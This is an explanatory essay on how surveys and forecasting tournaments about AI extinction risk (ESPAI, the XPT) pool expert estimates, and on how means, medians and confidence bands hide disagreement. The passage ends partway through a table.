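# Reporting disagreement about AI risk instead of a single pooled number

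## What one pooled probability says and what it leaves out

For about a decade, researchers have been asking AI experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. Some send surveys to thousands of AI researchers. Others run tournaments in which a smaller group of forecasters argue with one another for months before settling on their answers. Individuals also offer their own estimates, often without a fixed definition of doom or a date. Such an estimate has the half-joking name p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream" after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

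Newspapers usually report the result of a survey or forecasting tournament as one percentage. That percentage is pooled, meaning it is computed from many people's estimates, which can lie very far apart. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), two well-known AI researchers differ almost completely on the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero, so no single number can be close to both estimates. How much that matters depends on how the pooled number was computed and what the reader takes it to mean.

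### Putting a probability on a one-off event

Most percentages people meet in daily life come from counting past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash because it has records on thousands of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction through AI has no usable reference class. People have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Scientists have a theory that lets them extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of enormous ones, but there is no such theory for AI extinction, so forecasters have to rely on judgment.

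Philosophers treat a probability that rests on judgment as a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the classic way to measure one, which comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who says 20% thinks 20 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if the event happens. This definition is hard to apply to extinction, since nobody would be around to collect. The usual solution is to ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

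Orthodox Bayesian theory requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent, so that the chance of extinction and the chance of no extinction add up to 100%, and that they change in a prescribed way when new evidence arrives. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and one who puts it at 20% can both meet these requirements, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either has reasoned badly.

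Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to score a forecast of everyone's death, as Harford points out, and a good record on everyday questions helps less than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one refuses ever to go below 1%. Under the Brier score, a standard measure that penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to make roughly a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring better. The thought experiment is stylised and concerns only very low probabilities, but many answers about extinction fall in that range, and no track record a person could build up will show whether 0.1% or 1% is closer to the truth.

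A percentage also does not separate how likely someone thinks an event is from how much that person knows about it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a die that has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. Based on the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but between one and four of the six faces could have a star. Lohn proposes that forecasters divide their confidence into three shares: for catastrophe, against it and for ignorance. The probability then depends only on the ratio between the first two. A forecaster who puts 25% for, 75% against and nothing on ignorance has a probability of 25%, and so does one who puts 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% on ignorance.

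### Ten forecasters and three pooling rules

Suppose five forecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and another five put it at 20%. The example is invented, but the gap is realistic. Lohn cites a study in which the estimates of a skeptical group and a concerned group differed by more than a factor of 100.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 100.5 divided by 10, or 10.05%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. Ten answers have no single middle one, so by convention the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth, 0.1% and 20%, which is also 10.05%.

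The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.1% becomes 1 to 999, or about 0.001. The rule averages the logarithms of everyone's odds and converts the result back to a probability. With equal numbers on each side, this amounts to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

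√(0.25 × 0.001001) ≈ 0.0158, and 0.0158 / 1.0158 ≈ 1.6%.

The same ten answers therefore yield either 10% or 1.6%, with no mistake in either calculation.

Specialists call the plain mean "linear pooling" and the geometric mean of odds "logarithmic pooling". *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes both as ordinary averaging on different scales. The scale matters most for small probabilities. If the five low forecasters dropped from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean would fall only from 10.05% to 10.005%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.6% to 0.5%. Logarithmic pooling also fails if any forecaster answers exactly 0%, because zero has no logarithm. The analyst then has to substitute some small number, and the choice affects the result.

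Taking the geometric mean of forecasters' odds, rather than of their percentages, ensures that the pooled probabilities add up to 100%. In an example from the forum post *aggregating forecasts*, Alice forecasts an 80% chance of rain and Bob 99%. Pooling their odds gives 95.2% for rain and 4.8% for no rain. Pooling their percentages gives 89.0% and 4.5%, which together fall 6.5 points short of 100%.

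When an eleventh person joins the ten, the median becomes 0.1% if that person answers 0.1%, and 20% if they answer 20%. One answer can therefore change the median by a factor of 200, while the mean would be 9.1% in the first case and 11.0% in the second. No single respondent has that much influence in a survey of thousands, but when opinion splits near the middle, a slightly higher response rate on one side could shift the median just as much.

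Compare a different ten, all of whom say 10%.

| Group | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.1%, five at 20% | 10.05% | 10.05% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 20% |
| The same ten plus one at 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 20% |
| The same ten plus one at 20% | 11.0% | 20% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Ten at 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

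The two right-hand columns give the 25th and 75th percentiles. A quarter of the answers lie at or below the 25th percentile and three quarters at or below the 75th, so the distance between them is one measure of the spread, or how far apart the individual estimates are. The means of the split ten and the unanimous ten differ by 0.05 percentage points, but their percentiles are clearly different.

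Percentiles can also hide whether a group is polarised, meaning that its estimates gather in separate clusters with few people between them. The split group is polarised, but a hundred forecasters with 26 at 0.1%, 26 at 20% and the other 48 scattered anywhere between would have the same 25th and 75th percentiles as the split group, even though nearly half of them hold middling views. Readers could tell the two groups apart only by seeing all the answers.

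*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which one version of the question, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", got 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority of high answers pulls it up. A skewed distribution is not necessarily polarised, and the mean and median are not enough to determine whether the high answers form a cluster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises Field's survey of AI experts as finding two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and has a low p(doom), and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and has a high p(doom).

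### What a reader may take the figure to be

Readers can take a headline such as "experts put the risk at 10%" in at least three ways. They may read 10% as the best available estimate of the risk, as a description of what experts think, or as a sign that experts agree.

The mean doesn't show whether the ten forecasters agree, because unanimity and a two-hundredfold split produce practically the same figure. Everyone in the split group would reject the published number, since five of them consider it a hundred times too high and the other five consider it half of what it should be. Groups do sometimes need a common figure, though. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) mentions climate panels that must give a government a report and juries that must give a court a verdict. A figure pooled for such purposes is a compromise. Goossens and Cooke write in *Expert judgement* that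 gathering as many experts as possible and weighting them equally might achieve "a form of political consensus", but they want something more demanding for decisions about technical risks.

The pooled figure works better as a description of what experts think, if the wording is careful. For the split group, "the average answer was 10%" is accurate, but "experts think the risk is 10%" is not, because no member thinks that. The median has an advantage here because at least half the group gave that answer or a lower one, and if the group has an odd number of people, somebody gave exactly that answer. But a reader told that eleven forecasters had a median of 0.1% would be unlikely to guess that five of them said 20%.

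A description of people's views also needs to say whose views they are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject, taken before the event began. The mean answer to a close variant of the 2023 question was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, so the comparison doesn't show who is right. It does show that a mean is hard to interpret without knowing who was asked.

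The pooled 10% can be a sensible best estimate even though, as critics often point out, nobody in the group believes it. Suppose an outsider cannot tell which camp has the better arguments and gives each an even chance of being right. The outsider's own probability is then half of 0.1% plus half of 20%, which is 10.05%. But the even chance is the outsider's assumption rather than a survey result, and someone who trusted the low camp three times as much as the high one would get about 5% from the same ten answers.

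Other assumptions lead to other pooling rules. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling has a procedural justification, as a way for a group to reach a collective opinion, but no epistemic justification, meaning one based on the quality of the resulting belief. They find epistemic justifications for geometric pooling and for a multiplicative rule, and the choice between those two depends on whether people formed their opinions from shared or private information. Lohn gives an example in which two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Averaging them gives about 17%. But if each expert has separate evidence that mostly points away from catastrophe, the evidence adds up and the combined probability is 4.2%, lower than either expert's own. Forecasters of AI risk have largely read the same arguments, so treating their evidence as separate seems doubtful, but readers can't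 tell from a published average alone what its compilers assumed.

The difference can change a decision. A precaution that is certain to work and costs 5% as much as a catastrophe would is worth buying if the risk is 10.05%, but not if it is 1.6%.

Some critics think that no pooling rule can help. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining experts' predictions just turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower point that is harder to dismiss. Averaging improves accuracy when people err in different directions, but forecasters of AI risk may well share their biases, in which case asking more of them won't help. Both objections are to using the pooled figure as an estimate of the risk. It can still be used to describe what people believe, since a survey can report beliefs accurately even if people have poor grounds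 for them.

The ten forecasts support a carefully worded description. They support a best estimate only if the reader also assumes something about whom to trust, and they rule out inferring a consensus.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and what else to publish

Disagreement, the differences between people's estimates, is distinct from individual uncertainty, which is how unsure one forecaster is and which shows in the width of that person's own probability distribution. The ten who all say 10% have no disagreement whatever, and each of them might still be deeply unsure. (Economists have a formula that relates the two quantities.)

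Anyone who publishes a pooled estimate can restore some of what pooling removes by reporting more detail alongside the number, or in place of it if they think the number does more harm than good. They can show the spread with percentiles or a plot of every answer, which for the ten forecasters would at least make clear that the answers run from 0.1% to 20%. They can give a separate pooled figure for each kind of respondent, though this only helps if the groups match the split in opinion. They can also look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would move the two sides closer together, such as whether AI systems will stay controllable as they grow more capable.

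## The AI researcher surveys and the claim that half of them see a 10% risk of extinction

The 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% is part of a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 round is the newest, but the figures quoted in talks, newspapers and policy arguments come from 2022 and 2023. People have cited those two rounds to argue both that half of all AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction and that hardly any do.

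### The invitations and the questions

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could find contact details for who had recently published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The 2022 round had covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, 2,778 people responded, a rate that AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, puts at 15%. Respondents could get $50 for about 15 minutes' work. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people already worried about AI would have no special reason to reply.

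No respondent sees the whole survey, because AI Impacts shows most questions to a random subset of respondents, between 5% and 50% of them. This lets it cover more topics and try several wordings of the same question. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so a result based on 600 answers comes from a random sample of the respondents rather than only those who cared enough to reply.

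Four questions bear on extinction. Nearly everyone gets the broadest one, called the outlook question here. Respondents must assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divide 100% among five outcomes to show how good or bad they expect the long-run impact on humanity to be. The best outcome is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

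Near the end, each respondent also gets one of three more direct questions. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and contain the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what comes before or after that phrase:

- The plain question names "future AI advances" as the cause.
- The control question names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
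- The 100-year question repeats the plain one and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results for the 2023 round:

| Question | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Plain | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
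| Control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The means are higher and further apart. The mean was 9% for the outlook question, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes 16.2% for the plain question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% for the next 100 years.

Some of these differences are logically inconsistent. The control question had twice the median of the plain question in both 2022 and 2023, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Part of the explanation is that people favour round numbers. Few respondents pick a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median is 5% when 47% of the answers are 10% or more, and 10% when that share reaches 51%. That four-point difference, which chance could plausibly produce in groups of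 this size, was enough to double the median.

The outlook question had the lowest mean, although one might expect it to have the highest, because it asks respondents to assume very capable AI and "extremely bad" could include more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have made them assign less to the worst one, whereas the direct questions only gave them a blank to fill in. Grace and colleagues consider the answers to all four questions mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

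Whether researchers grew less worried between 2022 and 2023 also depends on the choice of statistic. On the outlook question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, as it had since 2016. These results are consistent, because the median does not change when people above it lower their estimates without going below it. The mean probability of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, so respondents did not simply become more optimistic. AI Impacts invited researchers from four more venues in 2023, but their views were similar to those of the other respondents.

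### Accurate headlines that give different impressions

An editor with the 2023 results on the desk could have printed any of the following headlines without an error.

| Possible headline | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk of an extremely bad outcome | Median, outlook question |
| AI researchers' average estimate of extinction or similar is 16% | Mean, plain question |
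| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction or similar from loss of control | 51%, control question |
| Most AI researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm | 68% put more probability on good outcomes than on bad ones |
| Most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk of an extremely bad outcome | 58%, outlook question |
| Researchers' average estimate of disaster falls by a third in a year | Mean, outlook question, 14% to 9% |
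| Most AI researchers blame fears about AI largely on misunderstanding | 55% of the 671 people who got a question about this |

The headlines are compatible, because the same researcher can expect advanced AI to turn out well, give catastrophe a 10% chance, and think that most people who worry about AI have misunderstood the research. Many respondents held similarly mixed views. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

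Altogether, 64% of respondents were uncertain enough to put some probability on both extremes, and respondents also disagreed a lot with one another. Grace and colleagues show both the uncertainty and the disagreement in a chart of 800 randomly selected answers, which range from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism.

Most newspapers reported the 5% figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The differences in wording mattered. TIME correctly reported that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes, which makes clear that the figure comes from a range of answers.

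Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as the researchers' collective view. The article opened with a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the respondents who were asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, and their question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction" for extinction or disempowerment, but the mean for that question was more than three times as high.

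These are small errors, but each one removes evidence that researchers disagree. AI Impacts did better in its own one-sentence summary, which said that median respondents put 5% or more on extinction or similar, and that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more. This describes part of the upper half of the distribution but leaves out the lower half, where 42% of respondents put less than 5% on an extremely bad outcome.

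### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

Before the 2023 results appeared, a different figure was already famous: half of AI researchers were said to see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from their inability to control AI. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made this claim in *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk he gave with Aza Raskin. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used a shorter version in an essay for TIME that spring, comparing AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers thought might end humanity.

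Harris mentioned an inability to control AI, so his claim traces back to the control question in the 2022 round. That year, 162 of the 738 participants answered the question. Their median was 10%, so at least half of those 162 put the risk at 10% or more.

Critics of the claim have focused on its sample of 162 people, which is probably smaller than most readers would picture on hearing "half of AI researchers." The claim has a worse problem than its small sample. AI Impacts picked the 162 at random from its respondents, so the margin of error on a share of one half is about eight percentage points either way. The outlook question, which 559 people answered that year, also had 48% of respondents at 10% or more. "About half" was a reasonable description of the people who responded in 2022.

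The word "extinction" is harder to defend. The control question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could describe a world where billions of people are alive but no longer in control. The survey cannot show how respondents divided their probability between the two. AI Impacts concedes that the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Harris and Tegmark both shortened the result to "risk of extinction", which AI Impacts warns can mislead.

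The claim also became less representative in the next round of the survey, in 2023. Of the 661 people who answered the control question, 51% still gave a probability of 10% or more. Four times as many people answered the outlook question, and 38% of them gave 10% or more. Grace and colleagues summarise the 2023 results as between 38% and 51% "depending on how we asked", so "half" is the top of that range.

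Even the journal article is inconsistent about the threshold. In one passage it says that 41% to 51% of those who answered the direct questions gave "greater than 10%", and elsewhere that they gave at least 10%. Only "at least" can be right, because if 51% of the answers to the control question had been above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too, and it was not. The difference could be large, since so many people chose round numbers.

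The opposite error is to claim that only 5% of researchers were worried. The 5% is the probability that the middle respondent assigned to an event, not a share of respondents. The two are easy to confuse because reports on these surveys use percentages for both, sometimes in the same sentence ("38% gave at least 10%"). In 2023, 58% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, though readers may differ on whether that counts as being worried.

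### A narrower band with no more agreement

People have misread ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones in a subtler way. The chart of these forecasts does show a range around the pooled figure, but many readers would misinterpret it.

Respondents forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence by giving three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. The average curve reached 50% at 2060 in the 2022 survey and at 2047 in the 2023 survey. The chart shows a 95% confidence band around each average curve, and the 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 band.

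Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that researchers had not moved closer together, although the figure makes it look as if they had. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average view, and that precision improves as more people answer, however far apart their answers are.

Suppose researchers' probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is a lot of disagreement. The 95% band around the mean extends 1.96 × 30 / √n points on either side, where n is the number of answers. That is 2.2 points with 700 answers and 1.1 points with 2,800, so quadrupling the sample halves the band even though the researchers disagree just as much. With a million answers, the band could be too thin to see even if half of the answers were 0% and the other half 100%.

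Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual forecasts on the same chart, and these spread far beyond either band. A reader who sees both can tell how precisely the survey estimated the average and how far individual forecasts are from it. A news graphic that kept the bands but dropped the individual lines would remove the evidence of disagreement, and readers could easily mistake the bands for the range of opinion.

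The band also omits errors that would remain if more researchers were surveyed, even though the band would narrow. In the 2023 round, half of the respondents gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several fixed years. The first group expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, and the second group expected it in 34. A separate question asked when machines could do every occupation. The answers gave a date of 2116, nearly 70 years later than the date for every task, although the two events sound almost the same. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both involve judgement calls.

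### Whether the survey leans toward alarm

Scientific American called the 2023 survey speculative and suggested that it may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective. If worried researchers were keener to take part, the respondents would not represent the field. The questions might also have led people toward high answers. AI Impacts addressed both possibilities in its October 2025 reply.

The reply gives convincing evidence against the idea that unconcerned people quit the survey halfway. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who left early or skipped the direct extinction question was among the least concerned, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%.

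People who never started the survey are a bigger problem. They made up about 85% of those invited, and if all of them would have answered 0%, the median for the field would be 0%. AI Impacts can't rule that out by calculation, so it can only argue that it is implausible. It cites the vagueness of the invitation and a 2022 trial in which it sent invitations under different combinations of logos, some including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk. Response rates before reminders were similar across the combinations, at 8% to 9%. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too.

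Respondents who were already worried about AI do not explain why the median is as high as it is. The best evidence is that AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who answered "very little" or "a little" had a median of 5% on the direct questions, the same as everyone else.

AI safety specialists could have more influence on the other statistics. About 10% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, and this group would include most of the specialists. If everyone in this group answered 10% or more on the plain question, leaving them out would lower the share of respondents at that level from 47% to 41%. That would change some headlines, but a large minority of researchers would still appear to see a substantial risk.

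Other biases point in different directions. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, and they had higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their absence would have pulled the result down. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to explain why. Only 12 did, and two mentioned wanting to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to settle anything, but their answers confirm that some researchers stay away because of their opinions.

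An earlier survey by another team gives some reason for caution about ESPAI's figure. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences and offered the same five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their 524 respondents gave a median of 2% for "extremely bad", less than half of ESPAI's 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the two surveys' questions were similar but not identical. Both medians are low but above zero. Still, ESPAI's median of 5% in every round is less solid than it sounds if a modest change in the survey can produce 2%.

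As for leading questions, AI Impacts tested its wording on volunteers who talked through their reasoning as they answered, and it used several versions precisely because it expected wording to matter. It also rejects the suggestion that people write "5%" when they mean something minuscule. Someone who wanted a whole number for a one-in-a-million risk would presumably write 0 or 1. (In another study, a change of answer format did lower such estimates enormously.)

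AI Impacts mostly agrees with the criticism that the forecasts are speculative. Grace writes that experts' predictions vary so widely that individual ones must be fairly inaccurate on average, and that readers should treat the pooled figures as rough estimates. The defence is that the survey shows what researchers believe. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and thousands of answers show that to be false, even if the 5% is far from the true risk.

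### A larger survey in which about 3% named existential risk

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry, which appears to refute the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of extinction.

The two percentages measure different things. ESPAI respondents estimate how probable an outcome is, while the University College London figure is the share of people who rank one particular danger above all others. A researcher might put the chance of human extinction at 10% and the chance that AI floods politics with fabricated videos at 95%. That researcher could reasonably name the videos as their main worry, because the videos are nearer and more likely. The same researcher would then be in both the 10%-or-more group in ESPAI and the 97% in London.

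ESPAI's respondents answered in much the same way. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by extreme concern, a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe came seventh. If AI Impacts had asked for a single main worry, it might well have found that only a small percentage named extinction too.

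The surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts criticises the London team for a 4% response rate, for not making clear how it chose whom to invite, and for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but a low response rate is a real weakness, both at 4% and at the 15% AI Impacts achieved. Better sampling would not make the figures agree, though, because even a perfectly representative group could produce both.

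Other surveys report different kinds of percentages. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. That figure counts people who think such a catastrophe is possible, however likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might agree or disagree, depending on what "plausibly" means to them. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about AI's eventual outcome and 17% were pessimistic, which is compatible with almost any set of probabilities of catastrophe. A journalist looking for "the share of AI experts who fear catastrophe" could take 3%, 17%, 36% or 51% from these surveys, but none of these figures measures that.

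### The surveys since 2023

AI Impacts published the newest ESPAI results, from the 2024 round, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title avoids the trouble that the 5% caused because it contains no probability that people could quote without its question, and it puts the researchers' uncertainty first. The words "sooner than we thought" reflect a continuing shift toward earlier dates, which had already appeared between 2022 and 2023.

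The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, fewer than the 2,778 in the 2023 round, although AI Impacts' website introduces it as the largest of its kind at the time. If researchers disagreed as much as before, the smaller sample would make the confidence band around an average about a third wider than in 2023. Someone who took the narrow band in 2023 as a sign of growing agreement could now mistake the wider one for growing disagreement.

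By November 2026, press coverage of researchers' views had moved from the size of the risk to what to do about it. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed.

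The surveys asked different questions, so the difference between those figures may not reflect a large change of mind within three years. The 2023 survey asked what pace would make respondents most hopeful, and "stopping" was not among the answers. A majority for slowing down is also weak evidence of how likely respondents think extinction is. One researcher might want to slow down over a 2% risk of extinction, another might object at 20% because slowing down seems unworkable or costly, and a third might be thinking mainly about jobs.

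## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its separate medians

AI Impacts' respondents spend about 15 minutes on their answers and never discuss them. In contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants wrote forecasts about threats to humanity, joined teams and debated, and were rewarded for changing one another's minds. The institute then published a separate median for each kind of participant. On extinction through AI, the highest median was more than 12 times the lowest, and the answers within each group differed even more.

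### Participants, stages and rewards

Just over half the participants were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, along with a few who study dangers to humanity in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes both groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future", without ranking one above the other.

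The tournament sought experts partly through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call on the Effective Altruism Forum from psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team. The call asked interested experts to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Many of the forum's readers consider AI one of humanity's greatest dangers, so the call probably reached more worried experts than an advertisement in a computer science journal would have.

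Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, before the institute combined the two groups in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's written case and made its final forecasts. All participants received background material, including any earlier expert estimates, and had to explain their reasoning.

Rewarding accuracy is straightforward for questions that resolve within three years, but questions about 2100 resolve too late for that. For the long-range questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will answer. This gives forecasters a reason to understand their opponents, though someone could win by accurately predicting the answers of a group that turns out to be wrong. The institute also offered money for persuasive explanations.

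The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. ESPAI's direct questions also covered disempowerment, so the two sets of medians aren't directly comparable.

### Four medians and the answers behind them

Grace and colleagues give one combined head count for the AI, nuclear and biological experts. They summarise the tournament's forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 as follows.

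| Group | People | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 29 | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 30 | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing answers and computes the median of each. They show how far a median might have shifted with other participants of the same kind. Like the bands in ESPAI's chart, they don't show the range of opinion. The AI experts' median is imprecise because there were only 29 of them, and its interval runs from about half a percent to 10%.

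The size of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts depends on the date in the question and on how one measures it.

| AI-caused extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

The ratio between the two groups' medians falls from 200 to 8, while the difference grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. A journalist who reported only the 2100 medians would leave out the question with the largest relative gap.

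Superforecasters also disagreed with specialists about nuclear war. Their median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074%, while the median among the 14 nuclear experts was 3%, about 40 times higher. This could be because specialists know of dangers that generalists overlook, or because people who fear a particular danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, and the medians are consistent with both explanations.

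Forecasts varied much more within the groups than between them. Six superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the other superforecasters, the lowest forecast was about one in 100 billion, and the highest was tens of billions of times larger. Most of the AI experts' forecasts were between 0.1% and near certainty, with two far below the rest. The general existential risk experts agreed most closely, but even their forecasts varied by a factor of ten or more.

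Knowing that someone is a superforecaster is therefore little help in predicting that person's estimate. Separate medians show that the groups tend to differ, but a reader who sees only "0.38% against 3%" might wrongly assume that the members of each group agree with one another.

*Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum post that analyses the tournament's data, combines all 163 answers, leaves out the seven zeros, and converts the rest to annual rates. When these rates are converted back to total risk by 2100, 90% of them lie between roughly one in a million and 37%, and the median is about 1%. The mean annual rate is 0.12%, which is 22 times the 0.0055% given by the geometric mean of odds. Leaving out the zeros raises all of these figures a little because it removes the most skeptical participants, six of whom were superforecasters.

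### How the invitations set the overall median

The 1% figure is the median of everyone who gave a non-zero answer, but it doesn't match any of the four groups' medians. It also depends heavily on how many people from each group took part.

If all 162 people in the first table had given their own group's median, the overall median would be 0.38%, because the 88 superforecasters are a majority. If 15 of the superforecasters had declined to take part, the 74 experts would outnumber the remaining 73, and the overall median would be 2%, about five times as high, even though nobody had changed their forecast.

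Real answers vary within each group, which makes the change more gradual. The next table shows a hypothetical tournament of 100 people, all superforecasters or AI experts. Each group keeps its actual median, and its answers form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. This spread is assumed to keep the calculation simple.

| Superforecasters | AI experts | Overall median |
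|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.46% |
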